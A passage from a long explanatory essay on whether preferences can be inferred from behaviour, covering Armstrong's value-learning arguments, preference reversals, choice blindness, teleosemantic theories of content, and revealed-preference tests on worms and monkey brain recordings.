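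Armstrong had made much the same argument in an essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Under a later repost, a reader suggested that a little common sense might be enough to rule out the bad candidates. The reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich with it. The reversed reward function implies that the reader would rather have been stabbed, so the reader thought we could reject it. Armstrong answered that ruling out one reward function provides at most one bit of information, and that so many others remain that we would end up writing the sensible one by hand. The reader thought that each such example would eliminate a great many bad candidates. They never agreed on how many assumptions are enough, but both accepted that we need some.

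Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

A reader of Armstrong's original essay suggested a fairly weak assumption: people learn. Suppose a baby is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, it eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time it reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that choices improve with practice, we can infer that the baby prefers the cupcake without assuming that its first choice was rational. A baby that got steadily better at frustrating its own preferences would behave the same way, so we still have to assume that it isn't doing that, but this is a much weaker assumption than rationality.

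### Is a preference like a temperature?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that "this agent has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. This extends Dennett's intentional stance, but Armstrong wants to know which preferences to satisfy, not just what people will do. All the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so we can't use predictive success to decide which preferences to satisfy.

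On this account, one interpretation seems obvious because people evolved to understand each other by empathy. Empathy makes some explanations feel simpler than they are. "Thor is angry" feels simpler than a theory of electromagnetism, but it would be much harder to explain to something that had never experienced anger. Armstrong still thinks we can use empathy and self-reflection to define our preferences to some extent, but he denies that an outside observer without our kind of empathy would have to find the same ones.

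One reader replied by comparing reward functions to temperature scales. We can represent temperatures by any numbers we like, and higher numbers can stand for hotter or colder things. On Anders Celsius's original scale, for example, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100. Someone who tried to heat a room by maximising the number might therefore freeze it. But this doesn't make heat a matter of interpretation, because only the choice of scale is arbitrary. The reader thought that having many models of someone's preferences likewise doesn't make the preferences subjective.

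This is a good answer to the minus signs. A planner that seeks low numbers, combined with a reward function that gives apples a low number, may just be the ordinary account of Nora with the signs reversed. But physicists can say which of two objects is hotter without choosing a scale, because heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one. An account of preference has to supply a similar fact that determines which end of Nora's scale is the preferred end.

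If preferences are defined by their effects, the option Nora prefers is the one she steers towards, so she cannot prefer pears but unfailingly steer towards apples. Armstrong could fairly say that this definition is a normative assumption. It is a reasonable one, though, since we also need a convention about what "hotter" means before we can measure temperature.

The comparison with heat is less helpful for ordinary mistakes, because tiredness and temptation can affect what people do but not which way heat flows. A smoker may light a cigarette every morning and sincerely wish she hadn't. If we define preference by steering alone, she prefers to smoke. If we say that she prefers not to smoke but has a weak will, we need other evidence of what she wants, such as her regret or the steps she takes to quit. The theorem is most troubling in cases like this, because both explanations are believable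 and neither implies that she always defeats her own aims.

### Would a complete map of the brain help?

Armstrong wrote the essay on stances in reply to a reader called Veedrac, who had pointed out that two functions can be equally simple mathematically even if the people they describe are not equally simple to build. One such person competently pursues good outcomes, and the other pursues bad outcomes but perfectly bungles the attempt. This suggests looking inside the person to work out what they prefer.

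Armstrong's original essay contains an example meant to show that even complete knowledge of the mechanism may not be enough. An agent can press either of two buttons. It keeps pressing the first until an outsider presses a third button, marked X, and then it switches to the second. If the outsider presses X again, it switches back. That is the agent's entire program, and it allows at least three interpretations:

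- The agent wants to press the first button, and X is like coercive brain surgery.
- The agent wants to press the second button, and X frees it from an annoying social obligation.
- The agent always does what it wants, and X changes what it wants.

One reader asked why we shouldn't say that the agent has no preferences. The reader compared it to a pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses its button and the tip retracts, though nobody thinks the pen has preferences. Armstrong replied that many of the human values we haven't examined closely behave like the agent, because they change in response to considerations of doubtful relevance. That may be true, but we can compare those values with the rest of a person's behaviour and internal structure, while the agent has nothing else to compare.

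In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds how its parts work and connect. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels, which might identify one part as the agent's beliefs and another as its preferences. These labels don't follow from how the parts are connected. If they only have to preserve that structure, we can swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or give a part an unrelated label such as "tuna".

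To rule out silly labels, we have to say more about what preferences are like. For example, they usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in them often come with a personal crisis. Armstrong thinks a few such assumptions might be enough to identify a person's preferences, but he also takes seriously the possibility that beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled for anyone to separate.

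One commenter suggested that a map of the brain could exclude some explanations that behaviour can't. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, nearly every movement on the ice changes direction. A description that separates each team's goal from its tactics needs only one small change, while we would have to rewrite a list of movements. The brain might separate preferences from knowledge and skill in a similar way. If altering one circuit changed Nora's choices among drinks in cafés, at home and on trains, but left her knowledge and skill unchanged, it would be misleading to describe her as a planner that ignores reward, even though that description fits her behaviour. The map wouldn't settle the sign of her preferences, because a brain could represent good options by either high or low activity. We would still need a definition to determine which options she preferred.

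Another commenter wondered whether any part of the brain has to correspond to preferences at all. Perhaps onlookers calculate a preference from many parts of the brain, and the brain itself never does the calculation. Preferences would still be real, just as Nora's tea has a temperature even though no single molecule in it does.

### Two ways to ask about a bet

All this assumes that Nora has a reward function to find. Some experiments suggest that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them.

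In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. A pair from a later experiment shows the idea:

- *Safe bet:* a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1. On average it pays $3.86.
- *Long shot:* an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50. On average it pays $3.85.

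Participants first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73 per cent) set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

This is a *preference reversal*. If someone chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $3.50 and the long shot for $5, her answers form a cycle. She ranks the safe bet above the long shot, the long shot equal to $5, $5 above $3.50, and $3.50 equal to the safe bet.

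The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that something about the experiments had produced the effect, and in 1979 they reported an attempt to remove it. Participants might have had no reason to think hard about imaginary bets, so they gave 44 people a flat fee and had another 46 play for real money. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them. In the group with real stakes, the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, happened only 13 per cent of the time. If people were just careless, we would expect the two kinds of reversal to be about equally common.

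Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers who staked their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot, probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. Only a minority came from circular preferences. The same year, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found that reversals largely disappeared after an experimenter had run a money pump on people a few times. So people can make their answers consistent when inconsistency costs them money. It is less clear whether they discover a ranking they already had or settle on one to avoid losing more.

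### The face they didn't choose

Asking people to explain their choices may not settle the matter either. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, found that people sometimes explain a choice they never made. In some cases, though, people surely do know why they acted. One reader of Armstrong's essay argued that a person can know he went to the shop to buy milk, even if someone else could invent a theory on which he hates milk and went for another reason.

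In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including those they later claimed to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. They noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Their explanations were just as detailed, emotional and confident after a swap as without one. Some gave reasons that couldn't have been behind the original choice, such as the dark hair of the woman in the photograph when they had picked a blonde. Others seemed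 to remember their real reasons, and praised the smile of someone who looked solemn in the photograph. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

Later studies have found the effect repeatedly, but how often people notice varies a lot:

- *Faces with different expressions.* In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones.
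- *Altered ratings.* *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of changes to their own ratings, which were on a scale that ran from "sympathetic" to "not sympathetic".
- *Younger participants.* In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10 per cent of adolescents noticed at the time, although more than half said afterwards that they had. Among children choosing toys, between 51 and 63 per cent noticed at once.
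- *Identification decisions.* In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people detected 19 per cent of manipulations immediately and 61 per cent at some point.

These results are hard to interpret because some people reported noticing the swap only later, not at once. Some may have noticed and said nothing out of politeness, and others may have claimed to notice only after the experimenter hinted that something was odd. The original experiment also asked people to choose between strangers' faces, a choice with few consequences for them. In the disturbance test, the swap is like bringing Nora coffee instead of tea, and most people accepted the photograph they were given. This is good evidence that they didn't care much which photograph they ended up with. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference when they pointed, and Johansson and colleagues accept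 that people can form specific and detailed intentions. The results do show that a fluent, confident explanation of a choice is poor evidence of what led to it.

### Noisy, built on the spot or fictional?

One response to these experiments is that people have stable preferences and act on them imperfectly. A common version, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(βu), where u is the utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. On the scale from the gambles earlier, tea had a utility of 1 and coffee 0.8. If β is 5, Nora chooses tea over coffee with probability

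1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.73

If β is 50, she almost never chooses coffee, and if β is 0, she chooses at random. The model would explain why she occasionally orders coffee for no apparent reason. It doesn't explain the reversals in betting, because it makes the option with higher utility more likely to rank higher however the experimenter asks. To fit the results, we would have to add a separate bias that raises the price people put on long shots.

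Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options in several ways, such as how honest or how beautiful they are. Then she weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can, to produce a ranking. Finally, she acts on the ranking. The weighing depends on the context and sometimes fails. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country with no political freedom might be unable to rank either above the other or call them equal.

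This fits the bets well, since people may give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between them and to the prize when pricing them. It also explains how a person's preferences extend to options she has never met, which a bare ranking does not. But a model of this kind will predict very little unless the values from which people construct their preferences are fairly stable, so the proposal moves much of the search for something stable from preferences to values.

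Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also respond to Armstrong and Mindermann. They propose starting from *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors are sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this will treat Nora as someone who broadly pursues her goals but sometimes cuts corners, and will give more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer. They say this "may avoid" the problem. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because resource rationality is itself an assumption about how people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely hard to carry out. They also objected that explaining biases as efficient in our ancestors' environment assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is clearly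 false. That objection is weaker against a version that considers only the limits a person faces now.

Observers could also try to make people easier to model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, so any method of inferring it must assume some model of how people express preferences. They tested whether people could be led to express their preferences in a way that fits a chosen model more closely. If preferences are partly constructed when someone asks, it may be hard to tell whether such an intervention reveals them more clearly or changes them.

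A more sceptical response, given by several readers of Armstrong's essay, is that preferences are a useful fiction. One wrote that values belong to the map and not the territory, and that we only need them because people are too complicated to describe in full. Another replied that values are partly in the territory, because people also model themselves. Someone who thinks "I'm the sort of person who drinks tea" may order tea partly for that reason. Choice blindness experiments provide some support for this reply. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta et al., 2014) reports that studies have found people come to like a rejected option more within seconds of an experimenter passing it off as their choice. This suggests that people's beliefs about what they prefer can change what they go on to like, and so are more than a summary of their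 behaviour.

None of the three responses has to be right about every preference. The one reader who defended the comparison with temperature gave the example of preferring a happy and meaningful life to a life of pure agony. Almost any way of asking or testing would give the same answer, so it would be strange to call that preference a fiction or say that the question created it. At the other extreme, a preference between two bets whose average winnings differ by a cent may depend on how the question is asked. The definition by effects can accommodate both cases, because the way someone asks a question is one of the circumstances that can vary. If Nora picks tea whenever a waiter asks her to choose, but would always pay more for coffee, she has two narrower tendencies and no overall ranking of the drinks.

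## Are preferences about the world or about the system's own signals?

Suppose someone burns a candle beside the heater's temperature sensor, which keeps the sensor 25 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat is still set to 20 degrees, so on a frosty night the heater stays off until the room cools to −5. The heater then runs just often enough to keep the sensor at 20, and the water in the goldfish bowl freezes.

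The disturbance test suggests that the heater's goal was a warm sensor rather than a warm room. An open window cools both, and the heater brings both back to 20 degrees. But the candle makes their temperatures differ, and then only the sensor returns to 20.

We can interfere in the same way closer to the switch. Suppose the sensor sends a voltage along a wire to the switch. If someone adds a small voltage to the wire, the heater will keep the total voltage at the switch steady while the sensor's own output changes. The last signal before the switch always passes the test.

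Nora also tastes tea through a chain of signals from her tongue to her brain. If the same reasoning applies to her, she prefers one pattern of nerve firing to another, rather than tea to coffee.

### A sister on Mars

One participant in an online discussion of utility functions accepted roughly this conclusion. They held that people only ever evaluate their own reactions to an imagined version of the world, not the world itself, and that human preferences are therefore about experience.

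Another participant offered a counterexample. Suppose a being that never lies gives you two options. Your sister can live well on Mars but never contact you again, or she can die and a chatbot with no feelings will impersonate her in happy weekly chats. Either way, you will forget having chosen. The participant would choose the first option without hesitation, although the second would give them more pleasant experiences.

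The sceptic replied that the thought of choosing the chatbot hurts *now*, and that people reject the chatbot to avoid this pain. But this doesn't explain why the thought hurts. The future with the chatbot contains more pleasant chats, so if only experiences mattered, it should be less painful to imagine. The obvious reason it hurts is that the sister is dead in that future.

A follow-up to the discussion, Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, identifies a mistake behind the sceptic's view. A person who maximises expected utility scores each action, a, by adding up the utilities of the futures it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

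EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here w is a possible future. De Blanc argues that U can depend on anything the person can predict about w, including how many people in it have ice cream. The sceptic can object that the calculation happens in her mind, and that the outside world affects her decision only through her mind, so U seems able to depend only on her experiences. De Blanc replies that this confuses the mind that does the calculation with the future mind that appears in it.

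One commenter illustrated the difference with a choice between two pills for someone whose best friend is dying.

| | What happens to the friend | What the chooser believes afterwards | Better for the chooser's experience? | Better for the friend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | Recovers | The friend died | No | Yes |
| Pill B | Dies | The friend is well, and they still talk | Yes | No |

Most people would presumably choose pill A. Someone who chose pill B would also do the whole calculation in her head, so we can't tell what a preference is about from where the calculation happens.

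Another commenter objected that an agent has only sense data. To apply a utility function about the world, she must first reconstruct the world from her perceptions, so the function ultimately takes perceptions as its input. That is true, but the function can still be about the world, just as a weather forecaster's predictions are about rain even though she works entirely from instrument readings.

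The sceptic's deeper worry was what makes anything in a head "about" something outside it. A round rock may resemble the moon, but it isn't about the moon unless somebody treats it that way. One participant answered that a mind, unlike a rock, uses its model to choose actions that make the world match its plan. This separates minds from rocks, but the heater also acts on its signal, and we still don't know whether that signal is about the room.

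### The robot and its stamp counter

*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) describes a robot that always picks whichever trinket will leave it with the most stamps. Some naive philosophers call it a stamp collector. Then they discover that the robot is running a program that gets information about the world only through a few sensors. They reason that the program has no access to the real stamps, so it must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

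Soares answers that the program has no "true access" to the counter either. The counter is hardware, and the program can change it only by setting off physical events, just as it does to change the number of stamps. Although the chain of events is shorter for the counter, the robot contains no little person who controls its memory but not its arms. The counter's location inside the robot therefore doesn't make it a better candidate for the goal.

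Increasing the counter could still be the robot's goal, and we can test this. Someone offers the robot a choice between gaining one stamp and having ten added to its counter without gaining any stamps. It takes the stamp. It also takes the stamp when the alternative is to set the counter to its maximum. The philosophers then decide that refusing must increase some other internal quantity, which they call "stampyness". When that explanation fails too, they invent "micro-stampyness". Their theory now fits any choice the robot could make, so it predicts nothing.

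Soares's own explanation contains no step that involves wanting. The program:

1. builds a model of the world from its sensor data, including how many stamps it has;
2. goes through the actions available to it;
3. predicts how many stamps it would have after each one;
4. outputs the action with the highest prediction.

An engineer could build a different robot that predicts its counter in step 3 instead, and that robot would take the ten points. Both robots maximise the predicted number in step 4, so we can't tell from that what either one is trying to achieve.

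So a system's effects can show that its goal lies outside it, as long as its model represents the world and its own signals separately. The heater has no such model, and we can't offer it a choice between a warm room and a warm sensor. Even the robot's choices don't always show what it wants. If someone gives it forgeries that its sensors can't distinguish from stamps, it will collect them whether it wants stamps and is mistaken, or wants anything that looks like a stamp.

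### What a signal is for

Many philosophers think the answer in cases like the forgeries depends on the system's history. Their approach, teleosemantics, explains what an inner state is about by its biological function. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the aim is to show how states inside a purely physical agent could represent the outside world as a matter of objective fact, a possibility the sceptic in the Mars debate denied.

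The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the usual notion of function. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A diseased heart still has that function even if it can't pump. Likewise, a state can have the function of tracking something and fail to track it, so these theories allow for mistakes.

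The philosopher Fred Dretske started from *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if, in the right background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A signal R indicates a condition C only if R never occurs without C. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, unless squirrels in the neighbourhood have started ringing doorbells. An indicator therefore can't be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske said that R *represents* C if selection or learning recruited R for indicating C and for causing some movement.

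He saw a problem with this in a kind of marine bacterium. Tiny magnets inside it direct it down towards sediment with little oxygen, where it can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented the way to safety, but we could also say that they correctly indicated magnetic north, as they always do. This is the candle problem again, which philosophers call the problem of distal content.

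Dretske argued in 1986 that for a creature's inner states to be about the world rather than its own signals, it needs several ways to detect the same thing and the ability to learn more. Garson defends this view in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with the example of a kangaroo rat, which enters the same inner state whether it sees a rattlesnake or hears one. The state isn't about a snake-shaped image on the retina, because a rattle produces it too. The rat can also learn that a certain smell means a snake, and then learn other signs, so no fixed list of signals, such as "image or rattle", captures what the state is about. The best candidate is therefore the snake.

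The heater has one sensor and learns nothing, so on this account there is no fact about whether the candle fools it. Dretske accepted a similar result for organisms with only one way of detecting something.

Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's meaning depends on whatever *uses* the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if some slaps are false alarms. The bacterium's steering system likewise needs the magnets to point towards less oxygen, whether or not they also point north. On Millikan's theory, then, the bar magnet causes an error.

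We can extend this to the heater. Manufacturers chose the design because it keeps rooms warm, and nobody would buy a heater to warm a sensor in a freezing room. By that standard, the sensor's reading is about the room, and the candle makes the reading wrong. But the heater then has its goal only because people wanted warm rooms, so the heater can't help explain what wanting is.

Papineau applied the same approach directly to desires. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that explains why past selection favoured the ability to form that desire. This still defines desires by their effects, but only past effects count.

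### Why refuse a pleasant illusion?

Suppose a machine could give Nora pleasant but false experiences for the rest of her life, including visits from her sister, who is actually in serious trouble. Nora refuses the machine because she wants her sister to be safe.

Dretske's approach can explain this. Nora can find out how her sister is by phoning her, reading her letters or asking a neighbour, and she can learn to use methods that nobody has invented yet. So her concern is not about any particular set of signals. The machine would give her the signals without making her sister safe.

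On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, what matters is that concern for relatives spread because it led people to help their relatives. In the Mars debate, one participant compared a gene that makes people want to help their relatives with a gene that makes them only want to *look* helpful. People with the second gene would search for the easiest way to look helpful, so they would help less and the first gene would outcompete the second. A gene for wanting only to *feel* that one's relatives are safe would presumably do badly for the same reason.

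Some people might gladly accept the machine. They may simply prefer pleasant experiences, and a theory of content has to allow for that preference as well.

### Sunrises, snorf and flies

If we use history to identify what a preference is for, we can also pick an effect that is too remote. Natural selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to babies, but many people want sex and don't want babies.

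The philosopher Paul Pietroski made the point with imaginary creatures called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an enjoyable inner state in response to red. Those kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here", and the kimu have no desire to see red. But they would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

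Millikan accepts this result. It is hard to see why we should, because the flag is a disturbance test, and it shows that the kimu seek red even when red is fatal. Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics fits this test, because she holds that a perceptual state represents what the system was selected for *responding* to. Kimu eyes respond to red and have never responded to the absence of snorf.

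A frog is a harder case. It snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets a fly. Jerry Fodor argued that if all the small, dark, moving things near the frog's ancestors were flies, selection can't determine whether the frog's visual state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts, for example, were selected because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. This rules out by-products that didn't help survival, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because responding to a dark speck and swallowing food are successive steps in the process that kept frogs alive. Neander holds that the state is about the visible features, and Millikan holds that it is about the food.

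*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defends a solution that would make such contents precise. Bergman thinks we could instead accept that some representations are indeterminate, much as some words are vague, and that human beliefs and desires needn't be indeterminate as a result. That seems reasonable for frogs. If a frog would snap at a lead pellet every time, nothing in it may settle whether it wants food or specks. But if someone tells Nora that her cup contains a perfect imitation of tea, she can drink it or send it back, and either response rules out some interpretation of what she wants.

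### Swampman

Another objection to teleological theories comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined a freak collision of particles producing an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks philosophy, and Davidson's family can't tell him from the original. But nothing in Swampman's brain is there because of selection or learning, so on a teleological theory he has no beliefs or desires.

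If the same thing happened to Nora, her duplicate would appear in the café and go after tea just as persistently as Nora would. It is very hard to believe that the duplicate wouldn't prefer tea.

Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with a story in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car. The needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it can't have failed, even though we are tempted to call it broken. He may be right about the gauge, but Nora's duplicate is different because she successfully steers towards tea.

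Millikan and Neander reply that a theory of content is about the real nature of thoughts, just as chemistry is about the real nature of water. A liquid that looked like water but had a different molecular structure wouldn't be water. In the same way, Swampman's states might resemble desires without being desires. This is a good reason not to reject the theory because of one strange case, but it doesn't show that the real nature of desire is historical. Whether it is depends on how well the theory handles actual creatures. The example of people who want sex without babies suggests that a creature's history can be a worse guide to its desires than what it would do now.

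### Does a preference need a past?

The most useful part of Dretske's answer may not need history. The kangaroo rat's state is about snakes largely because the rat can learn new signs of them, and an accidental duplicate of the rat could learn the same signs. Barry Loewer raised this possibility in 1987. He had objected that a creature's list of learned signals stops growing when it dies, and he suggested that Dretske might appeal to signals the creature *could* have learned, though he wasn't sure this would work.

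Someone who defines preferences by their effects can turn this into a further test. We fake one of the system's signals, let the system get evidence of the fake from another source, and see whether it corrects for the fake. If Nora learns that a chatbot has been writing her sister's messages, she will stop trusting them and go to look for her sister. The heater has no other source of evidence, so it keeps the room at −5. A heater with three thermometers that ignored whichever one disagreed with the other two would be somewhere in between, because it could correct for one candle but not three. A system that would change course on learning the truth has made a mistake, as Fred did with his boxes, so we can also explain error without mentioning selection.

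History still seems necessary for preferences about particular people. Suppose the coincidence in the café also produces a duplicate of Nora's sister. Nora wants the woman she grew up with to be safe, and would still mean that woman even if she couldn't tell the two apart. Nora's duplicate grew up with neither of them, so it is unclear which woman the duplicate's concern is about, or whether it is about either. The relevant history here is past contact rather than selection, and Nora's duplicate can prefer tea to coffee without it.

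## How do nervous systems produce preferences?

If a duplicate of Nora formed by chance, it would presumably prefer tea because its brain would match hers. To find out what in a brain makes an animal rank one thing above another, experimenters first need a way to check whether the animal ranks things consistently. Economists have a test for this that uses only choices, so it works on animals that can't answer questions.

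### Three oranges and two apples

Suppose Nora spends 8 dollars a week on fruit. One week oranges cost 2 dollars each and apples cost 1, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. The next week the shop swaps the prices, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

Either purchase would make sense by itself, but they don't fit together. In the first week, 2 oranges and 3 apples would have cost 7 dollars, and she could have spent the last dollar on a fourth apple. In the second week, 3 oranges and 2 apples would also have cost 7 dollars, and the last dollar would have bought a fourth orange. Write u(3, 2) for the utility of 3 oranges and 2 apples, and assume that more of either fruit is better. Then:

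u(3, 2) ≥ u(2, 4) > u(2, 3) ≥ u(4, 2) > u(3, 2)

The ≥ signs mark where she chose one bundle over another she could have afforded, and the > signs mark where one bundle has an extra piece of fruit. Together they imply that a bundle of 3 oranges and 2 apples is better than itself, so no utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit fits both purchases.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all loops of this kind, including ones that run through many purchases, while Samuelson's weak axiom only compares purchases two at a time. Some utility function fits all of a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

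In 1972 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring the size of a violation by how much we would have to shrink the buyer's budgets before the contradiction disappeared. Each week, the bundle Nora turned down cost 7 of her 8 dollars. If we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs less than seven eighths of her budget, the contradiction disappears, so she scores 7/8, or about 0.88. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

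### A worm with 302 neurons

Researchers had already given the GARP test to adults and children. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to a microscopic worm with only 302 neurons.

In a small Y-shaped chip, a vacuum clamp held each worm's middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, leaving its head free to swing between them. One stream carried *Comamonas*, on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. Electrodes recorded each contraction, or "pump", of the worm's throat as it swallowed.

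Pumping takes energy, so pumps can play the role of money. If the bacteria are twice as dense, each pump brings in twice as many, which halves the price:

price = 1 ÷ density

Each time the worm pumps, it takes in food from only one stream, so it can't eat more of one food without eating less of the other.

Katzen and colleagues offered worms seven combinations of food densities and tested between 13 and 48 worms on each. Each worm fed on one combination for 12 minutes. Some worms had been trained by spending the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. When the two foods were equally dense, both trained and untrained worms preferred the better food, and the trained worms preferred it more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups made most of their pumps in the other food. Neither group's average choices violated GARP.

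This result is weaker than it sounds, because a worm that divided its pumps at random would have had an 87 per cent chance of passing the same test. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' behaviour and used it to predict their choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which a random chooser passes only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted choices passed in at least 98 per cent of simulations. That is better evidence, but no worm faced the harder test. Each worm also faced only one set of prices, so the finding of consistency applies to the worms' average behaviour, and individual worms could be less consistent.

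The predictions passed because the worms pumped at about the same rate in both foods and kept their heads for longer in whichever stream was the better deal. Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two goods, a chooser must satisfy GARP if she never spends a smaller share of her budget on a good when it becomes relatively cheaper. Nora broke this condition by spending 6 of her 8 dollars on oranges when they were expensive and only 2 when they were cheap. A few sensory neurons that adjust how far the head bends could be enough to produce the worms' behaviour, and the worm wouldn't have to calculate or store a utility.

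Katzen and colleagues therefore warn that passing the test doesn't require reasoning or show that any took place. Passing also doesn't show what the worms are maximising. They weren't trying to eat as much as possible, or as much of the better food as possible, because either aim would have kept them almost entirely in one stream. Their choices don't fit a simple estimate of how fast the food would make them grow either.

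In the published reviews of Katzen and colleagues' study, one reviewer asked whether the worms were really trading off two goods. If the better food released more of some attractive smell, a worm could pass the test by following that smell, and two dilutions of one food could have produced the same result. The paper gives some evidence against this explanation. The two foods give off different mixtures of chemicals, and the one the worms liked less released more of the known attractants. Worms raised on either food also pumped more slowly when they met the other, which is hard to explain if the foods differ only in the strength of one smell.

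Preferences for the better food also depended on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In a separate maze test, mutant worms with very little dopamine had a weaker preference for the better food, and training didn't detectably change it. Similar mutants spent as much time on food as normal worms did, so a lack of experience probably didn't cause the weaker preference. Katzen and colleagues also recorded from one smell neuron that responded when the worm went from better food to worse, and responded more strongly after training. But this neuron's activity didn't correlate with the utility of what the worms ate or with how strongly they preferred the better food. So the worms behave as if they had a utility function, but nobody has found one in their nervous systems.

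### Juice and electric current

Researchers have found better candidates in monkeys. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, made while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three main groups of neurons:

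- *Offer value* cells respond to how much one of the juices on offer is worth, so one such cell might fire faster as the amount of grape juice increases.
- *Chosen juice* cells respond to which juice the monkey picks, whatever the amount.
- *Chosen value* cells respond to how much the chosen option is worth, so they fire equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple.

The last group is striking because one drop of grape and three of apple differ in taste and volume, but this monkey values them equally.

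But a neuron can track value without helping to produce the choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* by passing electric current through the region while monkeys chose between two juices. Cells for the two juices are mixed together, so the experimenters couldn't stimulate the "grape" cells alone. They relied instead on how offer value cells adjust to the range of values on offer. If a juice's value varies widely during a session, the same increase in firing represents a larger increase in value.

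For example, suppose the current raises firing by 5 per cent of the cells' full range. We can measure value in drops of apple juice. If grape offers vary over a range of 4 drops and apple offers over a range of 10, the current adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the value of grape and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the value of apple. A monkey that was indifferent between one drop of grape and two of apple should now need only 1.7 drops of apple, because

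2 + 0.2 = 1.7 + 0.5

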